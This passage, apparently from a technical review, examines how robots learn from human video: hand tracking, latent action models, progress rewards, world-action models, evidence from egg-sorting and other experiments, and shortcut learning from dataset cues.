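$$p_{\text{room}}=R\,p+t.$$

If someone carries a jar one meter across the kitchen, $p$ may hardly change while $p_{\text{room}}$ changes by a meter. An error in either estimate carries over directly into the action label. Wang and colleagues list several sources of error, including hands hidden behind objects and distances that a single camera can't measure well. A final step converts the hand's path into positions that the robot can reach.

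These paths record only how the hand moved, so the path of a hand slipping off a lid is as valid a training example as that of a hand opening it. Some methods also reconstruct where the hand touched the object and how the object moved, so their data includes the effect of the hand's motion.

Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) also use head movement in *ActiveScale*. They trained a version of π0.5 on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot data to control a robot with a camera on a third arm. When a person leans over to look into a cabinet, the model learns the lean as an action for that arm. Head movements are a clue to purpose because where people look depends on what they are trying to do, but the model is trained only to reproduce the movements.

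ActiveScale also uses text. Each clip comes with a label for the current step, and the backbone learns to predict its words $w_1,w_2,\dots$ from the images $o$ and the overall instruction $\ell$ by minimizing

$$-\sum_i\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},o,\ell).$$

Labels that name each action in a video teach a network the sequence of steps. A label can also state a purpose, as when an annotator writes "open the jar" under a clip in which the lid never moves. In that case the annotator has inferred the purpose, and the network learns only to match the annotator's label.

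Most labels are less detailed than that. EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a widely used collection of kitchen video, has 89,977 short segments, each labeled with a verb and a noun. Engineers could use a vision-language model to write fuller descriptions, but *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that current models identify visible objects more reliably than actions or intent. Automatic labels are therefore likely to be least reliable about purpose.

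### Scores for progress

Engineers can also use video to train a network that scores how well a task is going. If a clip has $T$ frames, the simplest method trains a network $v$ to predict how far through the clip each frame comes:

$$\min_v\;\big(v(o_t)-t/T\big)^2.$$

The increase from one frame to the next, $v(o_{t+1})-v(o_t)$, can then serve as a reward for a robot that learns by trial and error. Another method compares the current image with a picture of the finished task. A network $\phi$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and the reward is $-\lVert\phi(o_t)-\phi(o_{\text{goal}})\rVert$, which rises as the scene looks more like the picture.

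Both scores can reflect how the world changed, and a progress score can also reflect the order of the steps. They reflect the person's purpose only if the end of the clip shows it. Suppose that in every training clip the person opens the jar and then moves their hand away. An open jar then predicts a score near 1, but so does the hand being gone. Someone who struggles with the lid, gives up and lets go might therefore get a high score, which is the same problem as with the cup and the bowl.

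A picture of the goal has a similar weakness, because it doesn't mark which parts of the scene matter. If the dish towel has moved by the time the jar is open, a robot could earn reward by moving the towel.

### Latent actions

Tracking hands and writing labels both take effort, and neither works for all video. A latent action is a code for the change between two frames, which a network learns without any action labels. *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) describes the method that many later systems follow. It trains two networks together. An inverse model looks at a frame $o$ and the next frame $o'$ and outputs a short code $z$. A forward model receives $o$ and $z$ and has to predict $o'$:

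$$z=\psi_{\text{inv}}(o,o'),\qquad \hat o'=\psi_{\text{fwd}}(o,z),\qquad \min\;\lVert\hat o'-o'\rVert^2.$$

The code is too small to contain the whole next frame, so the inverse model has to compress what changed. In a video of one robot arm in front of a still background, the arm's action explains nearly all the change, and the hope is that $z$ will represent that action. A policy can then learn to predict the codes from images, and a small set of labeled recordings is enough to translate codes into real commands.

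Latent actions encode the visible change over a short interval, and the motion to the extent that it caused that change. They distinguish a slip from a successful twist only as different changes, not as a failure and a success.

The weakness is that other things change between frames too. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyze a version in which every network is linear. They write the next frame as

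$$o'=o+q+\varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the change that the action causes and $\varepsilon$ is every other change, such as somebody walking past. If neither depends on the current frame, they prove that training amounts to principal component analysis of $q+\varepsilon$. This is a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code stores the largest changes, whatever caused them.

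Suppose that hand movements change the image along one direction with a variance of 1, and camera shake changes it along another with a variance of 4. If the code can hold only one number, storing the hand movement leaves an error of 4 and storing the shake leaves an error of 1, so training to reduce the error makes the code store the shake. If the code can hold two numbers, it stores both, but a policy that learns to predict the code must then predict the shake too.

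Skilled demonstrations can make this worse. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues show that the code captures less about the action when the action correlates with the current frame. If people in the videos always reach for the cup, the forward model can predict much of the reach from the frame alone. Less of the code's capacity then goes to describing the reach, and more goes to whatever the frame doesn't reveal. The researchers suggest that more random behavior would produce better codes, but people rarely act randomly when doing everyday tasks.

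### Moving backgrounds and a few action labels

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the problem with four simulated walking and running bodies. They recorded 5,000 runs of each, playing videos in the background, shaking the camera and changing the body's color. With these distractions, the standard method, which also used the unlabeled video, did worse than plain behavioral cloning trained only on the few runs that had action labels.

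Nikulin and colleagues found that enlarging the code helped, even though a tight limit was supposed to force the network to keep only the action. A small code may fill up with the background, so they enlarged it from 128 numbers to 8,192, reasoning that a code that captures everything must include the action. They also stopped requiring the forward model to predict every pixel, and let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart. With some smaller changes, this made the codes eight times better, measured by how accurately a linear probe could recover the true action. But the resulting policies were only slightly better than cloning on the labeled runs.

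Action labels helped much more when the researchers used them earlier. Usually the labels serve only to translate finished codes into commands. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels while the code was still forming, by adding a term that penalizes codes from which the action is hard to predict:

$$\min\;(\text{prediction error})+\beta\,\lVert Wz-a\rVert^2.$$

Here $a$ is the true action, $W$ is a trainable linear map, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term, which applies only to labeled frames. In the shaking-camera example, storing the hand movement gives a loss of 4 and storing the shake gives a loss of $1+\beta$ (if the action also has a variance of 1), so the code switches to the hand once $\beta$ exceeds 3. In the experiments, labeling about 2.5% of the data multiplied performance by 4.2 on average. The policies scored 44% as high as policies cloned with every action labeled.

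Those labels came from the same simulated bodies as the unlabeled video. Human video has no such labels, because nobody recorded the commands to the person's muscles. An engineer can instead use tracked hand movements, or labels from a robot that looks and moves differently, but the 2.5% figure may not hold for either.

With a head-mounted camera, it is also less clear what counts as a distraction. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) treats each image as the product of a state that the agent controls and outside variation that has no influence on its actions. A person's head movements don't fit neatly into either category. They are noise for a robot with a fixed camera, but they are part of the action for the ActiveScale robot, which would lose something it needs if a method removed all camera motion.

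### Predicting what happens next

A world-action model predicts what the cameras will see and produces robot actions to go with it. Runway's *Praxis-1*, a recent example, uses the video company's pretraining to control real robots. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) contrasts such models with VLAs that react only to the current observation.

*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four ways to build one. In the easiest to follow, a video model first imagines a future frame $\hat o_{t+k}$ from the current frame and the instruction, and an inverse dynamics model then works out which action would lead there:

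$$\hat o_{t+k}\sim p(o_{t+k}\mid o_t,\ell),\qquad a_t=f(o_t,\hat o_{t+k}).$$

The video model can learn from any video, and only $f$ needs robot recordings. The subgoal images that π0.7 receives work in much the same way. Other designs pass the video model's internal features to the policy without generating an image, generate video and actions together in one network, or use prediction only as an extra training task.

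Predicted video shows how the world changes, and longer predictions can also show the steps of a task. But generating good video is slow. According to *ZimaBlue* (2026), this can lower the rate at which the robot updates its actions, and many models that jointly predict video and actions predict the video only as far ahead as the actions. A model that predicts half a second of the jar clip will show the lid turning, but not the meal the person is preparing.

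Predicting what will happen also differs from identifying what a person intends. The model learns what usually follows a scene like the present one, so it can take scene shortcuts too. It also learns to predict failures. If one in five training clips shows a hand slipping off the lid, an accurate model should predict a slip about one time in five, and a robot that carried out that prediction would repeat the mistake. Engineers can avoid this by removing failures from the data or labeling them, as Ai and colleagues labeled clumsy episodes for π0.7.

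### Intent when an attempt fails

Suppose engineers remove failed attempts from the training data, then show the system a video of someone who struggles with a lid and gives up. A hand path or a latent action would describe the person's movements but not what they were trying to do. A model that scores progress would have to rate a scene unlike any in its training data.

A predictive model could do better, even if it were trained only on successful clips. Given the frames just before the hand slipped, it would probably predict an open jar, because similar scenes in its training data ended that way. That prediction differs from what happened, but it is a reasonable guess at what the person wanted. The model could therefore learn something about intent by learning what people usually achieve from a given starting point.

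This guess fails when the intention is unusual. Someone gripping a lid to tighten it may look much like someone trying to remove it. The guess also depends on the model having seen similar scenes, whereas Meltzoff's infants had never seen the toys. A model could still generalize from other objects that people pull apart, but the less familiar the object, the more the model would have to infer from the attempt itself.

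Researchers have tested whether video of failures helps models read intent. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) introduced a collection of "fail" videos from the web, in which annotators marked the moment when each action stopped going as intended. Models of the time were far worse than people at finding that moment. Training a network to judge the playback speed of ordinary video helped more than the other label-free tasks the researchers tried. *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) added labels for what the person was trying to do, because standard recognition models treated the attempt and the accident as a single action.

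In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) trained a model with little supervision on video of unintentional action and used it to predict people's goals. It matched or beat models trained on large labeled sets of successful actions, and they conclude that watching failures is crucial for learning about goals. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because some of the models trained on successes did about as well, so successful clips must also contain usable information about goals. Failures add cases in which the result and the purpose differ.

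A robot version of Meltzoff's experiment could use two clips with the same beads and cylinder. In one, a person tries to drop the beads into the cylinder and misses. In the other, the person tries to drape them over the outside, and they slide off. Both end with the beads on the table. A robot that completes whichever act the person attempted can't be relying only on the objects, the final scene or what people usually do with beads. It might still be using where the beads touched the cylinder, as Huang and colleagues would suspect. An engineer could test for that by showing the beads resting against the same places with no person in view.

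## What human video has been shown to teach robots

A robot may do better after training on human video because it gained a skill, such as folding a towel, or because it became more robust and can still fold the towel on a new tablecloth. It may also have learned a goal from the people in the video, such as which drawer the towel belongs in. A higher success rate alone doesn't show which of these happened. The best evidence about goals comes from a robot that sorted eggs.

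### A rule that only people demonstrated

Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested whether a robot could learn something from human video that its own recordings didn't contain. In the robot recordings, eggs went into cartons unsorted. In five hours of human video, people sorted eggs by color into two cartons. The robot then had to sort six white and six brown eggs the same way.

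The group also recorded three hours of video for each of three other tasks. The demonstrators wore one camera on the head and one on each wrist, and annotators wrote short descriptions of what each arm was doing. Reviewers checked that the person had followed the prescribed method and that both hands stayed in view, and they rejected about 10% of the recordings. The group fine-tuned π0.5 on equal amounts of human video and recordings of the most similar robot task. The model learned to predict the tracked hand movements and the written descriptions.

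| Task | New in the human video | Robot recordings only | Human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put three bottles on a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Put a necklace and a hair clip in their containers on a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table into a trash can and a dish bin | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons | The sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show the share of attempts that succeeded, the third shows the share of objects placed in the right bin, and the last shows sorting accuracy. The researchers ran 20 to 40 attempts per experiment.

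They tested the robot in the same kitchen and bedroom where people had recorded the video. Since the robot had already tidied spice racks and dressers in other homes, these two gains mainly show robustness to a new room. The dresser result may also involve a goal, because the robot had to learn which container each object belongs in. But the human video showed only one task in each room, so a policy that inferred the task from the room alone could have made the same gains. In another task, the robot had to sort tools into two compartments of a toolbox and latch the lids. Its own recordings contained the individual movements but not this combination, and human video raised its progress score by 59 percentage points.

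Egg sorting tests more directly whether the robot learned a goal. The rule to sort by color appeared only in the human data. Without human video, the robot's accuracy was close to the 50% that random placing would give. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own account of the work, reports that the policy trained without human video stopped improving at this task once pretraining included about 60% of the robot data. So the robot must have learned the color rule at least partly from the human video.

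The policy trained with human video probably also handled the eggs better, placing more of them overall. If both policies had placed all twelve eggs, the rise in accuracy from 57% to 78% would have put about 2.5 more in the right carton, but the actual increase was 4.

Kareer and colleagues separated reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong place for an object, from dexterity errors, such as fumbling it. On the other three tasks in the table, human video mainly reduced reasoning errors. With the spice rack, they fell from 39% to 6%, while dexterity errors fell only from 29% to 23%. With the eggs, dexterity errors fell from 43% to 15%, but reasoning errors hardly changed, from 52% to 50%, so the robot had still learned the rule imperfectly. The small change in reasoning errors seems to conflict with the improved sorting, possibly because an attempt with one misplaced egg counted the same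 as an attempt with six.

### Movements or written labels

The robot could have learned the rule from the hand movements or from the written descriptions. π0.5 can work in two stages, first writing a short instruction such as "pick up the spice bottle" and then predicting the actions that carry it out. For the spice rack and the dresser, the robot did best when the researchers used human data to train both stages, rather than either one alone or neither.

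Both the movements and the labels in the human video helped on these tasks. When only the writing stage had learned from people, the robot didn't always follow its instructions. Told to put the necklace in the jewelry box, it sometimes put it in the organizer. When only the action stage had learned from people, the instructions were often wrong. The model kept writing "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had picked up the bottle, which blocked the rest of the task.

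For the eggs, the robot ran without the writing stage, so the action stage alone had to choose a carton based on each egg's color. This is evidence that the robot didn't need written steps while sorting. But the labels may still have helped during training, because the same network learned to predict them from the images, and the action stage received them as input. A label that mentioned a brown egg and the right-hand carton would have linked the color to the carton.

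The comparison of the two stages didn't include the eggs, so it can't settle the question. Training on the same hand movements without any labels would settle it. Kareer and colleagues also don't report what instruction the robot received during the egg test. "Sort the eggs by color" would reveal part of the rule, while "put the eggs in the cartons" would not.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether the robot had learned to move brown eggs to the right or to put them with other brown eggs. Both rules give the same result if brown eggs always belong on the right. A crossed test that started with a few brown eggs in the left carton could distinguish the rules, but the researchers report no such test. Their result does show that color affected where the eggs went, which is enough to call sorting by color a learned goal in the behavioral sense.

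### The need for varied robot data

Human video helped only if the model had already trained on varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models first trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the scene and task combinations in the team's data for the robots they tested. A final version also trained on data from many other kinds of robot. Adding human video did not help at 0% or 25%, but the gains were large at 75% and 100%, and larger with the other robots included. On the dresser task, human video brought no gain at 50% or below and may have made the policy worse.

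To look for an explanation, the researchers compared how the models represented human and robot images. They averaged part of the backbone's output for each image and plotted the results with t-SNE, which arranges data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to lie close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot images formed separate groups, which overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. All the models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the difference came from pretraining.

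Perhaps a model that represents a hand and a gripper similarly can apply what it learns from one to the other. The plots are consistent with this idea but don't prove it, because a t-SNE map can distort distances and the researchers didn't alter the representations to see whether the robot's behavior changed. The overlap also doesn't show what the shared features represent, which could be the purpose of the task or just the objects on the table.

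Another comparison suggests that the model learns from human video much as it learns from demonstrations on an unfamiliar robot. For table clearing, the group collected 400 demonstrations on a UR5, a different type of arm. Both the UR5 data and the human video improved the policy, but neither helped as much as demonstrations from the robot being tested. For the eggs and the dresser, human video was nearly as useful as data from the robot being tested.

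### Fifty thousand hours of video

The experiments with eggs, spices, dressers and tables used only 14 hours of human video, while Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 hours in *Open-HumanWAM*. They filtered five open collections, named in the table, and released the result.

| Collection | Hours before filtering | Hours kept | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanNet | 90,275 | 40,744 | Internet video with estimated wrist positions and machine-written captions |
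| EgoSuite-Open100K | 11,194 | 7,082 | Head-camera video with tracked hands and labels for tasks, scenes and steps |
| Gen-HumanEgo | 1,847 | 1,815 | Over 10,000 tasks in homes, businesses, industry and farming |
| EgoDex | 829 | 335 | 194 tabletop tasks |
| EgoVerse | 143 | 25 | Standardized laboratory tasks and open-ended activities |

Some of the collections are larger than the parts used here. HumanNet has a million hours in total, including third-person video, and the first release of EgoVerse has 1,362 hours from 2,087 people. The filters removed footage with hidden hands or unstable tracking, as well as long idle periods. They checked the quality of the movement data, but not whether people achieved what they were trying to do.

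Ma and colleagues trained a world-action model to predict future video and hand movements, then fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations. They used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and gave the model 50 demonstrations of each task against a plain background. The table shows the model's success rates when they changed the surroundings.

| Hours of human video | New backgrounds and tabletops | New lighting, clutter and table height as well |
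|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the original surroundings, the model succeeded in 87.9% of attempts without human video and in 87.4% to 89.0% with it. The video therefore made this model more robust without making it noticeably better at the tasks it had practiced. The success rate $S$ in changed surroundings followed

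$$S=a+b\log_{10}H,$$

where $H$ is the number of hours and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. On this curve, going from 100 to 1,000 hours adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In an earlier version of the model, each tenfold increase added about 16 percentage points with new backgrounds and 4 in the original surroundings.

Human video can also improve a robot's skill at a task. In the original surroundings, with only ten robot demonstrations per task, training on 5,000 hours of human video raised the earlier version's success rate from 34.5% to 50.1%. On a real robot that stacked cups, folded towels, put things in a drawer and tidied a desk, human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions. With a different tablecloth or lighting, it raised success from 2.5% (1 attempt in 40) to 67.5%. In all these tests, the robot demonstrations had already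 shown the task, so the results are little help in judging whether the robot learned goals from people.

Much of the benefit came from tracked hand movements. In one experiment, the researchers trained two models on 1,000 hours of video. The first learned only to predict future video, while the second also learned to predict hand movements for about half of the footage. With new backgrounds, the first succeeded in 13.0% of attempts and the second in 34.8%.

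The variety of tasks mattered as well as the amount of video. One series of datasets grew from 100 hours covering 62 tasks to 5,000 hours covering 2,288 tasks. Another ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset but included all 2,288 tasks from the start. Success rose faster in the first series, so its early datasets, which covered fewer tasks, must have led to lower success than the early datasets in the second.

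### Matching people with robots

*EgoScale* (2026) had already trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of human video with action labels. Ma and colleagues report that it found held-out error fell steadily as the logarithm of the hours increased. The success rates from RoboTwin are stronger evidence that more video helps, because held-out error can mislead. *EgoScale* then added a training stage with matched demonstrations, in which people and robots do the same tasks, to help the model apply what it had learned to a robot's body.

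Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEgo*, describe how such a stage can work. One of their models trains first on human video, then on about 20 hours of matched demonstrations, and finally on a large set of robot recordings. In the matched stage, every action is a movement relative to the current position and orientation of the hand or gripper. If $T_t$ describes that pose at time $t$, the model learns to predict

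$$\Delta T=T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+k},$$

which is the change in pose over the next $k$ steps. A hand and a gripper that both move 10 cm forward then have the same label, even if they started in different places. Wu and colleagues conclude that the value of human video depends on how well it is aligned with robot data as well as on how much there is.

Skills probably transfer more easily when the robot demonstrations show the same tasks as the human video. But a robot that then pursues the right goal could have learned it from either source, which makes it harder to tell whether the video taught the goal. The egg experiment avoided this problem because no robot had demonstrated the rule.

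### Training without any robot data

Another way to make sure the robot learned from people is to use no robot recordings. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *HumanEgo* for four tasks: serving bread, unstacking cups, watering flowers and turning a crank. For each task, a person wearing camera glasses recorded 30 minutes of video. Software replaced the person's arm in the images with a drawn gripper and calculated the position and orientation of each hand relative to each object.

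In one dimension, that relative position is the hand's position minus the object's. A hand at 45 cm reaching for a cup at 50 cm has a relative position of −5 cm, and so does a hand at 65 cm reaching for a cup at 70 cm. A robot gripper in the same place as the hand has the same relative position. In a flower-watering task, adding relative position to the raw video raised success from 7.5% to 85%, and the full method reached 95%.

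Across all four tasks, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, compared with 51.2% for the ACT policy, which was trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation per task. The type of policy explains at most part of this difference, because Wang and colleagues' own policy succeeded at serving bread in 95% of attempts when it learned from human video and 65% when it learned from teleoperated recordings. A human demonstration also took about 40 seconds to record, compared with 60 for a teleoperated one, and people's movements were smoother and more varied.

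This is strong evidence that video can teach a skill. There is also good evidence that the skill is robust. Success on two tasks stayed between 85% and 91.25% when the researchers changed the background, lighting, viewpoint or objects, or added distracting objects, making one change at a time. The bread-serving robot also coped with many arrangements of the bread and the plate, so it can't have just memorized a location.

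The experiment can't show whether the robot inferred a goal, because each policy learned only one task and received no instruction. A person also had to name the relevant objects before the software could track them. In the kitchen example with the cup and the bowl, this would be like telling the system in advance that only the cup matters.

### Human video compared with robot video

In *Ego-CEVR*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared human video with robot video, which shows a gripper instead of a hand. They trained a model to predict future video frames, then taught it to act from robot demonstrations. In the first test, they kept 50 robot demonstrations and added ten hours of either human or robot video without action labels. Success at pouring water was 60% without extra video, 75% with human video and 95% with robot video. For inserting a plug, the rates were 20% without extra video,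 30% with human video and 35% with robot video. For sorting packages, they were 60%, 80% and 85%.

Two harder tests used fewer demonstrations of the task being tested. In one, the robot had to stack blocks when it had only video of that task, along with demonstrations of pouring. In the other, a second model of robot had to pour after only five demonstrations of its own, with 50 more from the first robot.

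| Test | No extra video | Human video | Robot video | 50 demonstrations of the task on that robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks after demonstrations of pouring | 0% | 10% | 20% | 55% |
| Pour with a second robot | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% |

The block-stacking test is more informative about goals than the pouring tests, which show transfer of skill because the robot already had demonstrations of pouring. The robot had no recorded actions for stacking, but something it learned from the video let it succeed occasionally. However, the policy could have inferred what to do from the blocks in the scene. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per condition. If so, the difference between human and robot video in the stacking test was only two successes.

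These results seem to conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, who found human data more useful than the same amount of robot data. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of human data and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same demonstrations. With new backgrounds, the first model succeeded in 52.3% of attempts and the second in 45.6%. In changed surroundings, robot data had a slight advantage at 100 hours, but human data did better from 500 hours upward. The results probably differ because the two studies used different robot data. Zhou and colleagues used video of the same task, and in the harder tests it came from the robot they were testing. Ma's group used large collections recorded mostly on other robots, with less varied scenes than the human video.

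### Changing the goal in the same scene

None of these experiments includes a full crossed test of whether the goal came from human video. The closest is a demonstration with HumanWAM-Goal, a second model that Ma and colleagues trained on human and robot data together. It receives a picture of the desired result along with the instruction.

The researchers started the robot twice from the same scene and changed only the picture. With one picture, it put a bottle on the table in front of a green block. With the other, it put the bottle on top of a purple block, although it didn't always release it cleanly. After further training on robot demonstrations, the model could swap which bin got the toy cars and which got the plush toys. It also followed some pictures that showed human hands.

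These examples show that the picture affected the robot's choice, because a policy that relied only on the scene would have done the same thing each time. But they are selected examples without success rates. The researchers also didn't repeat them with a model trained only on robot data, so human video may not have been necessary. The picture also shows the desired result, so the robot didn't have to work out what a person wanted.

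Ma's group tested HumanWAM-Goal on 20 real tasks for which it had received no demonstrations. Adding 45,938 hours of human video to 14,618 hours of robot data raised its average success from 20.0% to 30.5%. The effect varied by task, with success rising from 60% to 90% at shaking a bottle but falling from 80% to 30% at lifting a block. With only ten attempts per task, some of this variation is probably due to chance. A picture showed the model the goal each time, so the average gain is better evidence of improved skill than of an ability to infer intent.

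A more direct test would use two sets of egg-sorting videos, one in which people put brown eggs on the right and one in which they put them on the left. Engineers would train a separate policy on each set, using the same robot recordings and only the label "put the egg in a carton". If the two robots sorted in opposite ways, the rule must have come from what people did in the videos. Testing whether a robot can infer what people intend would also require videos in which people fail.

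## Demonstrations that separate the goal from what merely accompanies it

Even a very large dataset can lack demonstrations that separate the right goal from the cues that usually accompany it. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, combines over a million episodes that different groups recorded with different robots, but policies trained on it still rely on such cues in the scene.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three of these policies in the SimplerEnv simulator. They told each one to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge part of the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 part. The scene resembled the RT-1 recordings, and the policies did what the robots in those recordings had done.

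### Datasets with little in common

Xing and colleagues analyzed 27 of the datasets in the collection. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset, and most datasets contained fewer than ten tasks. Images from different datasets also had little in common, because each group recorded in its own surroundings. Within a dataset, the images varied far less than those in datasets used to train vision models. A policy can therefore recognize the dataset from the background or camera angle and use it to narrow down the task.

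The same problem can arise inside a single dataset. In a Berkeley dataset recorded with a UR5 arm, people's activity changed the background at about the same times as the task changed, so the background predicts the task. The lighting in the Language Table dataset changed occasionally, but independently of the task, so it doesn't predict the task.

### How variety weakens a false cue

Write $u$ for the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for those that shouldn't, such as the camera angle. Their mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies:

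$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

The result is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

Now combine two datasets of equal size that share no values of $u$ or $v$, and suppose the two factors vary independently within each dataset. The camera angle then reveals which dataset a recording came from, which is 1 bit, and nothing more about the task. Each factor's entropy is the average of its entropies in the two datasets, plus that same bit. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, this gives

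$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

Suppose one dataset always shows a robot fetching ketchup, filmed from the left, and the other always shows it fetching milk, filmed from the right. Nothing varies within either dataset, so $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$. If each dataset instead has four equally common objects and four equally common camera angles, each of the four entropies is $\log_2 4=2$ bits, so $C=8$ and $\bar I=4/12\approx 0.33$.

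In the second case, the camera angle still reveals 1 bit about the target, because it shows which group of four objects the target belongs to. But the policy now has to get the remaining 2 bits from something else. It might still favor the objects that usually went with that angle, so $\bar I$ is only a rough guide to how strongly a policy will rely on the false cue.

The false cue also weakens if the datasets overlap. Let $S$ be the sum, over both datasets and both factors, of the share of recordings whose value also occurs in the other dataset. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, and Xing and colleagues derive the bound

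$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+4-S}.$$

With complete overlap, the bound is 0, but the proof works only if each shared value is equally common in both datasets. Suppose every recording shows either ketchup or milk and is filmed from either the left or the right. In one dataset, 90% of recordings show ketchup and 90% are filmed from the left, while both figures are 10% in the other. $\bar I$ is then about 0.32 despite the complete overlap, because left-hand views still tend to go with ketchup. Engineers therefore need to match the proportions across datasets as well as share the objects and camera angles.

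The distance between the datasets may matter too. Xing and colleagues show that in a linear model starting from zero, if the two datasets' values of a factor are twice as far apart, the weight on that factor initially grows roughly twice as fast. In Open X-Embodiment, the datasets' instructions are fairly similar, but their images are far apart. This could explain why policies learn the visual cue first, although a VLA is not a linear model.

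### Varying viewpoints and positions in LIBERO

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues used the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. They removed the second bowl, so the tasks differed only in the remaining bowl's starting place and the instruction describing it. They built two datasets, each with its own starting places and range of camera angles, and recorded 200 demonstrations per task. They then ran a crossed test, with the bowl in one dataset's places and the camera at the other's angles.

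The group trained Diffusion Policy, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0. Either widening the range of angles within each dataset or moving the two ranges closer together made all three rely less on the shortcut. Some policies that had never succeeded in the crossed test began to succeed at least some of the time. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they could do the right one.

More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it received no instruction indicating which part of the scene mattered. The researchers chose the camera angles to find where each policy's behavior changed, so the results show which kinds of variety help, but not how much a real dataset needs.

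In one experiment, increasing the variety of camera angles reduced MiniVLA's success in the crossed test to zero. The researchers had gone from two angles to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own angle. With two angles, the view narrowed the ten tasks down to five, which is 1 bit of information about the task. With ten, it identified the task exactly, which is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. Varying the angle would have helped if every task had been filmed from several of the angles. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues also challenge the assumption that more diversity is always better, looking at diversity in tasks, robots and demonstrators.

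### A third object filmed from both sides

Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, using only the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, using only the right camera. Both bags were on the table each time. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings and then swapped the cameras, for example by asking for the snack bag while giving the robot the left camera's view. People watched videos of the trials, ten per condition, and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for no shortcut.

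The researchers then tried two remedies. One added demonstrations, filmed with both cameras, in which a third object, paper, went into a basket. The other generated the missing camera views by computer.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Computer-generated views added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

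With the third object, the robot still failed in a quarter of the trials but never showed signs of the shortcut, so those failures look like capability failures. Some of the higher success rate may also come from more demonstrations. The researchers report no comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations in the old pairings.

The added data linked the two datasets without showing the combinations used in the test. No demonstration showed the robot fetching the snack bag in the left camera's view. The rule "in the left view, take the tissue bag unless the request is for paper" would still have fitted every recording, but the policy learned to go by the object instead, perhaps because going by the object was simpler. Demonstrating each bag from both cameras would have ruled out the shortcut.

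Linking data may still be worthwhile when there are many combinations. Filming ten objects from five angles each means covering 50 combinations. Filming each object from one angle and an eleventh object from all five means covering 15, if one linking object is enough at that scale.

An engineer must already suspect the camera angle to think of filming the third object from both sides. Xing and colleagues don't identify which cues policies use in a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, so the engineer would have to guess or run crossed tests.

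### Editing the recorded images

The computer-generated views came from ZeroNVS, a model that generates a new view of a scene from a single image. The researchers used it to convert every left-hand image into a right-hand one and vice versa. The robot's action stays correct because moving the camera doesn't change where the bag is. This remedy addresses only camera angle, so it too requires an engineer who knows that angle is the problem.

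Object augmentation swaps the objects instead. In the recordings for another real test, the robot put either a banana or a watermelon on a plate. The banana was in front of the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon was in front of the right camera without one. Software cut the banana out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a watermelon in its place and put the banana elsewhere as a distraction. The recorded reach now led to the watermelon on a yellow tablecloth. The software did the reverse with the watermelon recordings.

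This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25, and also lowered it in SimplerEnv. The researchers didn't measure success rates in these tests because their image editing was too simple. A grasp recorded with a banana may also be wrong for the watermelon that replaced it.

Object augmentation requires the engineer to know less about the false cue. Swapping the fruit breaks its connection with the camera angle, the tablecloth and everything else in the background at once, so the engineer doesn't need to know which of these the policy was using, though they must still know that the fruit is what matters.

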